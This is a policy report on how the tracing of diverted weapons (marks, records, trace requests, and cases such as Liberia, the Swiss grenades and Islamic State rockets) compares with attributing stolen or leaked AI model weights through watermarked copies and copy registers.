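# Tracing and deterring the diversion of stolen or leaked AI model weights

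## What is diversion, and what would a trace of stolen weights have to show?

Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts until an AI model's output is useful. A language model is a very long series of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Almost everything the finished model can do depends on them. Developers have always had a commercial reason to guard them, and governments now have their own reasons. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank what AI security most needs, and a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first.

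Deterring theft usually requires some chance of finding out how the stolen item went missing. Arms investigators do this by reading the serial number on a captured weapon, asking the maker who bought it, and asking each successive holder who had it next, until they reach the point of loss. This is the place, time and holder at which the weapon left authorised custody. Whether anyone could trace a file of model weights in the same way depends on what kind of thing the file is, how many people have a copy, and what the trace would have to establish.

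### The file and its holders

Using a model's weights costs far less than producing them. RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect weights, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Training also requires data and know-how. Someone who already has the weights still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND then put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). They also need the architecture, meaning the layout of the model's operations, but they might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. They don't need the developer's permission, and the developer can monitor usage or close an account only while the model runs on machines it controls.

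The files are large but manageable. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, is a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A portable drive can hold that, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in about three and a half hours. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion weights and runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. RAND counted size as an advantage for defenders, because terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice or block. That helps less with smaller models, which are also the ones that companies can most easily ship to customers.

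Developers keep copies of a model's weights on the servers that train and run it, and they also ship copies to others. Cloud companies hold copies when they host the model, and early-access customers may receive the file before release. A bank or hospital that cannot send its data outside may license a copy to run on its own premises, and a government body may want one for testing or for work on a closed network. Liu and colleagues expect on-premises licensing to spread because the now dominant "mixture-of-experts" design uses only a small part of the model for each token, so strong models can run on ordinary company hardware.

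In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the company's o3 model. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), a Vox report that *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes at length, describes the delivery. The model went onto a supercomputer called Venado. By August, Venado was on a classified network and served researchers from three national laboratories, according to the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons (NNSA, 2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* names Microsoft as a partner in the work. If those weights surfaced elsewhere, an investigator would want to know which people at these organizations had access to the file itself and which could only query the model.

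Most users are in that last position. They reach a closed model through a paid API, which carries questions in and answers out, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model and run it. *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (Leung, 2026) draws this contrast. RAND observed that once a developer has published a model, securing particular copies no longer has any value. Stolen custody is therefore a problem for models whose owners still restrict who may hold them.

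### Diversion, in arms control and for models

In arms control, diversion is the movement of a controlled item from authorised to unauthorised possession or use, as Marsh (2019) defines it in *Preventing Diversion*. The Arms Trade Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2013 to regulate international transfers of conventional arms, has an article on diversion but never defines it, as Wood (2020) points out in *The Arms Trade Treaty*. The closest it comes is a line in the preamble that refers to preventing diversion "to the illicit market, or for unauthorized end use and end users", in the official British text (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Arms Trade Treaty*, 2015).

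Article 11 requires every state involved in a transfer to take measures to prevent diversion. The exporting state must assess the risk beforehand, and may demand extra documents and assurances or refuse the export. States along the route must cooperate and exchange information, where their laws allow and where it is feasible. A state that detects a diversion must take appropriate measures, such as warning other states, examining the shipment or opening an investigation. The treaty only encourages states to share what they know about smuggling routes, brokers and methods of concealment, and to report on the steps they took. Article 11 does not mention tracing, but Article 12 makes it possible by requiring states to keep records of export authorisations or actual exports for at least ten years.

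The vocabulary of arms diversion fits weights fairly well, but different parties authorise the transfer. The exporting and importing states authorise arms transfers, while transfers of weights, export law aside, are mostly authorised by the owner through a licence or an employment contract. Wood warns against defining diversion by authorisation alone, because a state can authorise a transfer that breaks an arms embargo. A developer could similarly agree to a delivery that the law forbids. Wood also notes that possession and ownership of a weapon can change hands at different times. With licensed weights, the two normally stay separate permanently, because the licensee has the file and the developer still owns the model.

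Diversion covers four situations. In an outside theft, an intruder copies the weights from the developer or another holder. In an insider leak, someone with access through their job passes the file out. In an onward transfer, an organisation that lawfully received a copy gives it to a third party, which arms officials call unauthorised retransfer. An onward transfer can be hard to tell from an insider leak, as when the French developer Mistral blamed a leak on an employee of an early-access customer. The distinction may depend largely on whether the customer knew.

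The remaining situation is use outside the licence, where the file stays where it should be but the holder uses it in a way the terms forbid. Project Ploughshares' *The risk of diversion in the arms transfer cycle* argues that discussions of diversion focus on arms reaching the wrong end user and neglect arms being put to the wrong end use, although the treaty makes the two at least equal concerns. Among open models, Moonshot's licence for its earlier model K2 provides an example. As Willison recounts, it required a company to display the model's name on any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. A company that left the name off such a product would be entitled to hold the file but would still be in breach. A trace might show whose copy is running behind a public service, but there would be no point of loss to find, and the owner would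 need to inspect how the company was using the model to identify the breach.

### Taking the abilities without the file

Press reports and research papers use "model theft" for several other things, and they need keeping apart from diversion because no weights move.

Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers to a large number of questions. The new model has different weights but does similar work. Technical papers often call it a "stolen model", which can be confusing. *DeepTracer* (2025), a study of watermarks meant to survive this kind of copying, uses the term throughout. No authorised copy has gone missing, so an investigator cannot trace the model to a holder and could at most look for the account that asked the questions. Liu and colleagues exclude distillation from their threat model because they assume their adversary cannot afford it at scale. That may be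 reasonable for a licensee trying to save money, but it is a poor assumption about a rival laboratory or a state.

Stolen access to a hosted model is a simpler problem than stolen weights. The thief uses another customer's credentials, but the model still runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can cut the connection as soon as it notices. In a later report on the algorithmic insights behind frontier models, RAND treats stolen know-how as a separate problem. It gives these insights their own security levels and finds them harder to protect than weights because they are more widely dispersed. An engineer can leave with an idea in memory, but can't memorize a trillion weights.

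### What a trace has to establish

If a file of weights turns up where it should not be, its presumed owner has to answer three questions in order, because each answer depends on the one before.

1. Is this our model, or a descendant of it?
2. Which copy was it?
3. Who let it go?

The first question is whether a model was derived from the owner's model, a relation called lineage. The owner must be able to recognise a descendant even if it has had further training, lost some of its parts, or had its numbers stored at lower precision. Features that training left behind by accident are sometimes enough to establish this. Copy-level tracing identifies which copy the model came from. It requires some difference between the copies, normally a secret mark that the owner places in each one before delivery, together with a copy register that records where each marked copy went and who could access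 it. If every holder received an identical file, the owner cannot tell from the file alone whose copy it was.

A hypothetical case shows why identifying a leaked model may not reveal which copy leaked or who was responsible. A developer has a model on its own servers and has sent copies to a cloud host, a bank, a hospital group and a government laboratory. A model under an unfamiliar name appears on a file-sharing site, and tests show beyond reasonable doubt that it descends from the developer's. The weights were therefore stolen or leaked from one of the five holders, including the developer. If all five copies were identical, the file provides no further evidence. If the copies carried different marks and the leaked one has the hospital's, there are still many possible sources. The hospital has nine administrators who could read the file, a maintenance contractor with remote access and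 a backup at a second site. The mark would be the same whether an intruder got in through any of these or the copy leaked from the developer's engineer who prepared it, before it reached the hospital.

Researchers distinguish between proving a model's lineage and identifying which copy leaked. Liu and colleagues write that proving a leaked model belongs to the vendor shows that an infringement occurred but cannot identify which licensee leaked it. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *EmbTracker* that existing marks give "only group-level proof of ownership" in federated learning, where several parties train a model together without pooling their data and each receives a working copy. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *CLMTracing* about models that write computer code, whose misuse they want to trace to an individual user.

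A mark in leaked weights identifies who received that copy, who may not be the person who leaked it. Zhao and colleagues blur this distinction when they say that their marks attribute a leaked model to "a specific culprit", as do Zhang and colleagues when they speak of identifying malicious users. Liu and colleagues' description of the adversary includes people who obtain weights by attacking someone else's service or supply chain, and in those cases the licensee named in the mark is a victim, perhaps a negligent one. Research on prescription drugs, quoted by Wood, distinguishes voluntary diversion, in which the holder supplies the drug to someone, from involuntary diversion, in which the holder loses it or someone steals it. The weights alone can't show which kind occurred. To find out, an investigator needs access logs, delivery records and people willing to answer questions.

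### How a copied file differs from a rifle

The analogy with arms has limits, starting with how the owner discovers a theft. A stocktake will reveal a missing rifle, but copying weights leaves the original in place and working. Unless somebody notices the transfer, the owner may learn of the theft only when the copy surfaces. By then, the logs that would have shown who let it out may be gone. If the thief uses the copy only in private, the owner may never have anything to trace.

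Weights are also easy to copy, and every copy of a marked set carries the same mark, whereas a serial number identifies a single rifle. If the hospital puts its file on four servers, all four copies carry the hospital's mark, so an investigator can't use it to tell which one leaked. But the mark's persistence also helps the investigator. A rifle may pass through a dozen dealers and thieves after its loss without acquiring a new mark, so the investigator has to trace it forward from the factory one holder at a time. An investigator who found a marked model at the end of an equally long chain could go straight to the last recipient whose copy the owner had marked.

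The ease of copying weights is also part of the reason so much AI policy concentrates on chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sums up the usual argument that computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable in ways that trained models are not. For example, officials can at least try to count processors, but they have no way to count copies of a file.

A mark also has to survive alteration. Criminals file serial numbers off guns, but the number occupies one small patch of metal, and filing it leaves a visible scar. Someone who holds a model's weights can change any of them, or all of them slightly, and still have a model that works. Designers of marks therefore want removal to damage the model, and Liu and colleagues require that any successful removal make it unusable.

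Finally, recovering stolen weights achieves very little. Seizing a stolen rifle takes it out of circulation, but an owner who gets a stolen copy of its weights deleted cannot show that it was the only copy. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of the time, and arguably two, had already leaked "irreversibly". Even a completely successful trace would not have reversed either leak, but it could have shown the owner which security gap to close and whom to hold responsible.

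## How is a diverted weapon traced back to the point where it was lost?

Investigators can usually identify the exact rifle they have found from its maker's mark and serial number. To learn who lost or diverted it, they also need records of each sale and transfer, and the record keepers must agree to search them.

The United Nations' *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace* (2005), usually called the International Tracing Instrument, defines tracing as following illicit weapons from their manufacture or import "through the lines of supply to the point at which they became illicit". The research organisation Small Arms Survey (2009), in its practical guide to tracing weapons in war zones, writes that the method depends on marks, records and cooperation.

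### Recording the weapon in the field

The person who finds a weapon is seldom the specialist who identifies it, so a trace begins with a record the specialist can use. Small Arms Survey's *Documenting Small Arms and Light Weapons*, a guide for soldiers, police, journalists and aid workers, recommends photographing the whole weapon from both sides, then every marking and distinctive part. The record should also include magazines, packaging and shipping papers, which may have their own markings.

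Investigators also record where, when and from whom they recovered the item. Conflict Armament Research's *Analysis of small-calibre ammunition recovered from Islamic State forces* (2014) covers more than 1,700 cartridges from Iraq and Syria, and gives map coordinates and a date of capture or firing for each site. Without such details, an investigator might be able to identify who bought the ammunition from the factory, but would have trouble showing that it was later diverted.

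Misidentifying a weapon does less damage if the record also includes the weapon's markings. The Kosovo Police Service listed 4,868 weapons collected over two years of amnesties and seizures. Small Arms Survey reproduced part of the list, covering seven rifles, and every model name in it was wrong. But whoever compiled the list had copied the characters on each rifle, running the model designation into the serial number. From those characters, an expert could tell that all seven rifles were Chinese and that one was a version for the American sporting market.

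### Identifying the make, the model and the individual weapon

A specialist tries to establish the weapon's model, manufacturer and serial number from the photographs. The model matters because factories tend to number each production run consecutively and file its records together. Two models from one factory may be decades apart, so a clerk who had only a serial number might have to search the records for all the years in between. The serial number has to be complete. Many contain letters before, after or among the digits, and leaving one out can make the weapon impossible to find in the transfer records.

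Under the Instrument, states should require each weapon to receive a unique mark at manufacture, with the maker's name, the country and a serial number. A state may instead keep a system of simple geometric symbols combined with a code, as long as other states can readily identify the country from it. Marks have to be exposed, readable without tools, durable and, as far as technically possible, recoverable. They go on a part whose destruction would permanently disable the weapon, such as the frame or receiver, the main body of the gun.

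An additional mark made at import can shorten the trace considerably. Small Arms Survey describes a Russian AKM rifle, made in Izhevsk in 1974, with a small triangle between two rivets on its receiver, an Iraqi military mark from before 2003. An investigator who recognises the mark can skip the rifle's earlier history and start by asking Iraq what happened next. The Instrument asks states to require import marks only "to the extent possible", but parties to the legally binding UN Firearms Protocol must require them. Small Arms Survey's *Connecting the Dots* (2006), a history and analysis of the Instrument, counts the lack of mandatory import marking as one of the Instrument's key weaknesses.

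Marks can also be false. Around two per cent of the weapons that Conflict Armament Research traces are counterfeit, according to its *A Case For Tracing*, and the share is much higher in West Africa and Afghanistan. In one case the organisation asked the Turkish manufacturer Girsan about two pistols bearing Girsan's name. Girsan had made one, and the other was an unlicensed copy. An investigator who trusted the name on the copy would have searched the records of a company that had never owned it.

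### Asking the holders of the records

Once investigators have identified the weapon, they send a trace request to the state of manufacture or import, and sometimes directly to a company. Under the Instrument, a state can request a trace of an illicit weapon found on its territory. The requesting state should explain why it considers the weapon illicit, describe the markings, type and calibre, and say how it intends to use the answer.

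A manufacturer may know only its first customer, so the investigator often has to send further requests along the chain, until a holder can't account for the weapon or the paperwork proves false. Conflict Armament Research calls a reply "expansive" if it contains everything the investigator asked for or more, "permissive" if it contains enough to continue the trace, and "dissuasive" if it contains no useful information.

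In 2003, a UN panel investigating the arms embargo on Liberia traced diverted rifles back to false paperwork. The panel noticed Serbian M70 rifles among both government troops and rebels, and sent some of the serial numbers to the defence ministry in Belgrade. The ministry confirmed that the Zastava factory had made the rifles in 2001 and 2002, and matched them to a shipment for Nigeria that a Belgrade company, Temex, had brokered. The panel knew from earlier enquiries that Temex had used a forged end-user certificate, the document that declares who will receive the arms. The shipment had gone directly to the forces of Liberia's president, Charles Taylor. Serbia then revoked Temex's arms-trading licences. Small Arms Survey calls this a textbook trace but a rare success.

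The rifles in that case were only a year or two old. To make older weapons traceable, the Instrument requires states to keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and all other records, including those of imports and exports, for at least 20. When a company closes, its records should go to the state. A state that receives a trace request should acknowledge it within a reasonable time and answer promptly and reliably. It may delay, restrict or refuse an answer to protect a criminal investigation, legally confidential information or national security, or if the requesting state can't guarantee confidentiality. If it does, it must explain why.

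All these duties are politically but not legally binding, so a state that ignores them violates no treaty. As Small Arms Survey recounts, supporters of a legally binding text vastly outnumbered opponents in the negotiations, but the United States opposed one throughout, and Egypt, Israel and Japan leaned towards opposing it. Opponents argued that a treaty would take effect only after a long delay and that some countries would find it hard to ratify. A political text would apply immediately to every UN member, including every producer of small arms. The negotiators accepted the political text on 17 June 2005, with their mandate about to expire. To reach agreement, they had also left out ammunition.

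States still meet every two years to review how the Instrument is working. About 140 attended the meeting in June 2026, according to Pax Christi International's *Report on the Ninth Biennial Meeting of States* (2026). The meeting ended without agreement on the final text because Iran and the United States objected to what they called gendered language and to several other passages.

### Crime guns in the United States

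United States law requires record-holders to answer trace requests. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires manufacturers and importers to mark every firearm, and requires licensed dealers to record each gun they acquire and the person or dealer they pass it to. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) traces guns only for law enforcement agencies with a genuine criminal investigation.

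ATF's *National Tracing Center* (2023) describes the procedure. Police send ATF a description of the recovered gun, which staff check first because about 30 per cent of descriptions misidentify the gun. Staff then search ATF's own data for a match, such as a theft report or a dealer's report that one person bought several handguns within five business days. If they find none, they contact the manufacturer or importer, then the wholesaler, then the retail dealer, each of whom has 24 hours to reply. The dealer's sales form names the buyer, and ATF passes that name to the police.

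Congress has barred ATF from spending money on centralising dealers' sales records, so staff often have to follow the chain from the start for each gun. ATF does hold the records of dealers who have closed, and between 2000 and 2021 it used them to complete traces for 53 per cent of the requests it received. ATF's *Fact Sheet* describes NTC Connect, a system that companies still in business can join. It lets ATF search their sales records, but only by serial number, and the data stay with the companies.

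The trace normally stops at the first retail buyer, the first person to acquire the gun who isn't a licensed dealer. If that buyer sells the gun privately, the sale won't appear in dealers' records. The trace may identify a later buyer only if the gun passes through a dealer's stock again. So an American trace usually gives detectives a name to follow up, but that person may have parted with the gun before it was lost.

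ATF (2026) gives examples in a leaflet defending the centre's work, so they are presumably among its best. After the shooting at Highland Park, Illinois, in July 2022, the original purchaser was found to be the gunman, and police arrested him within hours. After the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump at Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024, the trace led to a purchaser in Bethel Park, but agents needed further intelligence to identify the shooter.

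### Tracing without legal powers

Conflict Armament Research (CAR), an independent organisation founded in 2011, does the same work in war zones. Nobody has to answer its requests, because the Instrument provides for requests from states. Governments and companies still answered 40 per cent of the requests it sent between 2015 and 2019.

CAR also needs permission to see the weapons. Its field teams work alongside ground forces, local security authorities, governments and international organisations, according to Conflict Armament Research. They inspect weapons that state forces have captured, fighters have surrendered or hidden, or insurgents still hold. This probably shapes the evidence, since investigators see only what their hosts have recovered and are willing to show.

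Conflict Armament Research puts each item through four stages before publishing it:

1. Field investigators document the item and look for signs of diversion.
2. Analysts check the case for inconsistencies and uncertainties.
3. Where relevant, CAR sends a trace request to the manufacturer or to a government in the chain of custody. Requests to governments go to their missions at the UN in New York.
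4. CAR considers any objections that a government raises within 28 days, repeats earlier stages if necessary, and decides whether to publish.

After publication, anyone involved in the case has the right to dispute the findings or add information. CAR may withdraw the case from public view until it has resolved the dispute.

Manufacturers get a chance to comment earlier. Damien Spleeters of CAR described the process at a briefing reported by the trade newsletter WTTL. CAR sends the company the markings, photographs and context, and allows 28 days for a response. It then summarises the response and gives the company another 28 days to correct the summary. A company can also ask CAR not to name its distributors publicly. Keeping those names private probably gets CAR answers it would not otherwise receive, but it also prevents outsiders from checking every link in the chain.

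CAR publishes its results in a database called iTrace. *Tracking the illicit traffic in weapons* (Lewis, 2016) explains that iTrace uses technology that police forces also use to compare the remains of bombs from different attacks. Investigators can search it for weapons with similar features, neighbouring serial numbers or similar histories, even if the original sales records no longer exist.

### When there is no serial number to follow

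Investigators can sometimes use this kind of matching to locate a point of loss without a reply from the maker. CAR investigators had documented portable anti-aircraft missiles at a depot in Libya's Fezzan region. iTrace later matched missiles seized from smugglers and caches as far apart as Lebanon and Mali to batches at that depot. Lewis concludes that the depot was a significant source of diverted missiles and needed better security.

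Investigators generally have to trace ammunition by lot number, which every item in a production batch shares. Spleeters told The Defense Post that the United States had bought material from suppliers in the European Union and passed it to Syrian rebel groups, and that CAR had then found material with the same lot number held by Islamic State in Iraq. The exporting governments named the US Army as the purchaser, but the material could not be traced further because the United States has a policy of not answering trace requests. A shared lot number is good evidence that two groups drew on the same batch, but it doesn't show which crate was diverted or who handed it over. If all copies of a model are identical, a leaked copy likewise doesn't show which one was diverted or who passed it on.

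Shipping papers can narrow the search. CAR's investigators examine packing lists, cargo manifests and bills of lading (carriers' receipts for goods), then look into the shippers, transport agents and financiers behind a delivery. They also interview the people who were using the weapons.

A laboratory may be able to recover a serial number that someone has removed. Stamping a number into metal deforms the grain well below the visible digits, so filing them off leaves some of the deformed metal behind. Alabama Department of Forensic Sciences' *Serial Number Restoration* describes the usual method, which is to apply a chemical that reacts faster with the deformed metal and often makes the number visible again. White and Keller, in *Restoration of firearm serial numbers with electron backscatter diffraction (EBSD)*, used an electron microscope to reveal stamped marks that polishing had completely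 removed.

In 2009, Small Arms Survey reported that people seldom deliberately removed serial numbers from conflict weapons. Later findings make that harder to rely on. Henwood (2023), in *Obliterated Firearms Markings Documented in an African Country*, studied 126 firearms that Conflict Armament Research (CAR) had documented over ten years, all with identifying marks that local actors had removed. *Weapon Seizures in Bahrain*, a 2025 CAR report, also found a pattern of erased marks. These findings don't establish how common the practice is overall, but it is clearly no longer confined to street crime. Henwood also examined each erasure to determine what type of tool had made it, which could help link weapons from the same workshop even if their serial numbers can't be recovered.

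### The Swiss grenades in Syria

One trace that went through most of these steps began with a photograph of a hand grenade. A reporter accompanying Syrian rebels north of Aleppo took the picture on 28 June 2012, reportedly in the town of Marea, and the Swiss newspaper *SonntagsZeitung* published it on 1 July.

This was thin field documentation. In *Federal Council acknowledges inquiries concerning Swiss hand grenades allegedly used in Syria* (4 July 2012), the Swiss Federal Council complained that there were no photographs of the place where the grenade was found. It even concluded that there was no evidence yet of Swiss grenades reaching Syria.

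The picture was still good enough for identification. A blog post by charlenecleoeiben (2012), *Swiss grenades sent to United Arab Emirates ended up by militant groups*, gives the inscriptions as "Offensive OHG92" and "SM 6-03-1". The post is a weak source, and the official Swiss statements don't reproduce the markings. If the post is right, the grenade bore a model designation and what looks like a lot code, but apparently no individual serial number.

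By 4 July, Swiss officials had linked the grenade to a 2003 shipment by the manufacturer RUAG. The shipment contained 225,162 grenades for the armed forces of the United Arab Emirates, which had signed a declaration not to re-export them. Swiss officials could trace the grenade to this shipment using domestic information because it was both made in and exported from Switzerland.

The next step depended on the Emirates. The International Tracing Instrument doesn't list hand grenades, but Switzerland had leverage as a supplier. It froze pending arms export applications, recalled licences that companies had not fully used, and approached the Emirati authorities through both countries' embassies. The two governments then set up a joint commission.

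The Swiss government published the commission's findings on 21 September in *Swiss hand grenades in Syria* (2012). The Emirates had given part of the shipment to Jordan in 2004, saying they wanted to support Jordan's fight against terrorism. The grenades had "evidently" made their way from Jordan to Syria. Associated Press' *Swiss say grenades sent to UAE ended up in Syria* (2012) noted that the government did not elaborate.

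The trace therefore established an onward transfer to Jordan, but what happened afterwards is only inferred. Switzerland's statement identified no Jordanian depot, official or middleman. The grenades could have left Jordanian custody through theft, sale or another gift at any time in the eight years between the gift and the photograph. The gift is also a less clear-cut breach than it may seem, because Swiss non-re-export declarations have explicitly ruled out gifts and loans only since 2006. Switzerland tightened its terms for the Emirates, including by demanding a right to inspect the goods after delivery.

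## How often does arms tracing succeed, and why does it fail?

The Swiss officials who traced the grenade from Marea identified the shipment and the buyer, and found that the grenades had been given to Jordan, but never learned how they got from there to Syria. Tallies of arms tracing differ on whether a trace like this counts as a success, which is partly why published success rates range from under 10 per cent to almost 80 per cent.

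### Replies, leads and points of loss

Between 2015 and 2019, Conflict Armament Research (CAR) sent 3,087 trace requests to governments, manufacturers, brokers and other companies, and received 1,238 replies. This 40 per cent response rate includes "dissuasive" replies, which contained nothing useful. CAR reports that most replies were at least good enough to continue the investigation, and that 26 per cent led to a request to somebody further along the supply chain. It does not make clear whether this means 26 per cent of all replies or only of the "permissive" ones. If it means all replies, about 320 replies, or roughly one for every ten requests, led investigators to another holder. Some of the other replies may have answered everything, so that no further request was needed.

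A trace can require replies from several successive holders, so the share of traces completed may be well below the share of requests answered. If three holders each had an independent 40 per cent chance of answering, all three would answer about 6 per cent of the time. The odds depend heavily on whom CAR asks. Seven European states have each answered more than 95 per cent of its requests, and three holders that reliable would all answer about 86 per cent of the time. But one government that never replies can end a trace, even if all the others cooperate.

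For the owner of a stolen item, the most relevant figure comes from Conflict Armament Research's (CAR) *Typology of Diversion* (2018), which covers 11,093 cases of diversion from 23 countries. CAR almost always knew where the item was made and where it had ended up, but it could identify the specific point of diversion in just under 10 per cent of cases (1,072).

In 291 of these cases, CAR knew which state had last held the item but not whether that state had lost it to thieves, lost it in battle or given it away. In another 43, the cause was unclear. In the remaining 738, about 7 per cent of the total, CAR knew both where and how the diversion happened. For 178 of the 291 items, investigators identified the last state holder without anyone's cooperation, by reading that state's import or arsenal mark on the weapon.

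The 10 per cent is the share of documented diversions that CAR had explained by August 2018. This is a stricter measure than the share of trace requests that got a useful answer, because CAR requests traces for only some of what it documents. Asking about everything would overburden the governments and companies that answer. The figure therefore does not mean that tracing fails nine times out of ten when it is tried.

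### Why American traces do better

In the United States, police submitted 515,121 recovered crime guns for tracing in 2023, and ATF identified a purchaser for 411,207 of them, or 79.8 per cent. ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis* shows that the rate rose from 74.7 per cent in 2017 and levelled off at just under 80 per cent from 2021.

ATF counts a trace as successful when it identifies the gun's first retail buyer, who is easier to find than the point of loss. Of the guns traced to a buyer in 2022 and 2023, police had recovered 13 per cent from that buyer and 56 per cent from someone else, while the remaining 31 per cent had no known possessor. Many of ATF's successful traces would count as unfinished by the standard CAR used in 2018.

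The American system still benefits from compulsory marks, records and replies. It also has the files of closed dealers, which ATF used to complete 46 per cent of the traces police requested in 2022 and 2023. Somebody tracing a rifle across three countries has no equivalent archive, and often finds that a defunct company's papers are gone.

Dealers have also usually sold American crime guns recently. According to the Justice Department, the median time between a gun's last known sale by a dealer and its recovery in a crime was 2.9 years in 2023, down from 4.2 years in 2017. By contrast, more than 60 per cent of the Islamic State weapons that CAR could date were made before 1990. These measures aren't quite comparable, since an old revolver that a pawnbroker sold last year counts as recent in the American figures. But the gap is wide enough that age probably explains a good part of the difference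 in tracing results.

Compulsory records can't fully explain how often tracing succeeds, because success rates vary widely between US states that share the same federal rules. ATF's *Crime Guns Recovered and Traced Within the United States and Its Territories* (2024) gives rates for 2017 to 2021 of 85 per cent in Wisconsin, 62 per cent in California and 60 per cent in Hawaii.

### The rockets that reached Islamic State

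Conflict Armament Research (CAR) had its best-known success in the war against Islamic State. From July 2014 to November 2017, its teams worked along the group's front lines in Iraq and, until September 2015, in Syria. They spent 111 days inspecting what Iraqi and Kurdish forces had recovered. CAR's *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017) describes the results for 1,832 weapons and 40,984 units of ammunition.

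Reuters' *Arms supplied by U.S., Saudi ended up with Islamic State, researchers say* (2017) reported that Islamic State had looted most of its weapons from the Iraqi and Syrian armies. Tracing revealed more about newer items, especially anti-tank rockets and missiles. Factories in Bulgaria and Romania had made them, and the United States and Saudi Arabia had bought them, apparently for Syrian opposition groups.

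In the fastest diversion, a Bulgarian anti-tank missile passed from the factory, through American custody, to Islamic State in no more than 59 days. Iraqi federal police recovered its tube from Islamic State in Ramadi on 9 February 2016, and CAR recorded the markings nine days later. CAR sent a trace request to Bulgaria on 5 May and received a reply on 8 June. The manufacturer had exported the missile to the US Army on 12 December 2015 through Kiesler Police Supply, an Indiana company. The US Army had certified that it would be the end user and later confirmed delivery.

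CAR has much less evidence about what happened during those 59 days. The United States did not answer its trace request, and Kiesler declined to comment. The main clue is a photograph that the Syrian rebel group Jaysh al-Nasr published in December 2016 of its fighters with a missile of the same type and lot. Their missile had serial number 365, and the one from Ramadi had 286. The missiles probably came through the same supply line, but the photograph doesn't show that Jaysh al-Nasr ever held number 286, or how Islamic State got it. CAR's background information suggested that such weapons changed hands through captures in battle and mergers between rebel groups, but CAR could not rule out direct supply from Jordan or Turkey.

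In another case, some of the evidence came from an Islamic State video. Romania told CAR that it had delivered 9,252 rockets to the US Army on 4 December 2014. In July 2016, Islamic State released a video of equipment it had captured from the New Syrian Army, a rebel group that the United States had trained and armed. One crate in the video had the lot number of the Romanian delivery. Iraqi forces had recovered rockets from the same lot near Fallujah the month before, and CAR later documented more in Tal Afar and Mosul. The delivery contained thousands of rockets, so the ones found near Fallujah may not have come from that crate. Still, the video is good evidence that Islamic State captured at least some of the delivery's rockets from an American-backed group.

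The Saudi evidence also depended on Bulgarian cooperation. Bulgaria confirmed that it had exported one lot of 73-millimetre rockets to the Saudi defence ministry in December 2014. Saudi Arabia had promised in writing not to re-export, lend or rent them without permission. CAR found rockets from that lot in material recovered from Islamic State at Ramadi, Fallujah, Mosul and Tal Afar. It received no reply from Saudi Arabia.

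For the recent deliveries, CAR's evidence makes it much more likely that the rockets reached Islamic State through Syria than that the group captured them from Iraqi soldiers, even though the United States was also arming the Iraqi government. CAR had not seen similar items in Iraqi stocks, it had found matching lots with American-backed groups in Syria, and the time between export and recovery was too short for many intermediaries. This evidence is weaker than an answer from Washington would have been.

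Whether a trace revealed a breach also depended on what the buyer had promised. In 2002 and 2003, Romania sold rockets and rifles to an American company under import certificates that left the United States free to re-export them. CAR found some of those weapons with Islamic State too, but knowing their route didn't establish that the American buyer had broken any promise.

CAR alerted the exporting governments as it found these cases. They agreed that the United States had diverted the deliveries it had promised in writing not to retransfer. Belgian police used some of CAR's data in investigations into bomb components. In November 2018 the European Parliament voted 427 to 150, with 97 abstentions, for a resolution that criticised Bulgaria and Romania. The European Parliament's *Council's annual report in accordance with the operative provision 8* (2018) summarises the complaint that the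 two countries had not effectively complied with the EU's common rules on arms exports when buyers retransferred weapons in breach of their certificates. Members urged every EU state to refuse similar transfers, "notably to the US and Saudi Arabia", according to EU Reporter's *Arms exports*.

Those consequences were modest for such a well-documented finding. The resolution did not bind any government, whereas Serbia had revoked a broker's licences after the Liberian trace and Switzerland had frozen export applications over the grenades. EU rules already required governments to consider a buyer's record on re-exports before granting a licence. CAR gave them evidence of that record but could not make them act on it.

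### Weapons that nobody wrote down

The United States has lost track of large numbers of weapons that it handed out itself. The former head of the American-led command that trained and equipped Iraqi forces reported that it had issued about 185,000 AK-47 rifles and 170,000 pistols by September 2005. The command's property books listed only about 75,000 of the rifles and 90,000 of the pistols. *Stabilizing Iraq* (2007), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded that the military could not fully account for at least 190,000 weapons.

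Many of the 190,000 American-supplied weapons were presumably still with the Iraqi units that had received them. But if an insurgent had turned up with one, the command might have had no record of which unit had received it.

In 2004 the coalition ordered its forces to record serial numbers and obtain signed receipts, but nobody had to combine these records, and the command kept no central record until December 2005. Former officials blamed a shortage of staff, a distribution network that was not fully working until mid-2005 and the rush to equip units already in combat. Defence officials argued that the usual rules, including the requirement to register small arms, did not apply because Congress had paid for the programme outside the normal channels for military aid.

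GAO's *Afghanistan Security* (2009) tested weapons records in Afghanistan by trying to establish where individual weapons were or what had become of them. The United States had bought and shipped about 242,000 weapons between December 2004 and June 2008, and the army could not provide serial numbers for about 46,000 of them. From a random sample of the rest, GAO estimated that another 41,000, give or take 10,000, had a serial number on file but no record of location or disposition. Together these made up 36 per cent of the shipments. The command also had no reliable records for about 135,000 weapons from 21 other countries.

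GAO later told Congress that, without serial numbers, it was impossible to determine what had happened to the 46,000 weapons. The other 41,000 are more instructive for anyone planning to mark model weights, because their serial numbers had been recorded but not linked to a holder. A developer whose copy register had the same gap could not trace a leak, however well it had marked each copy.

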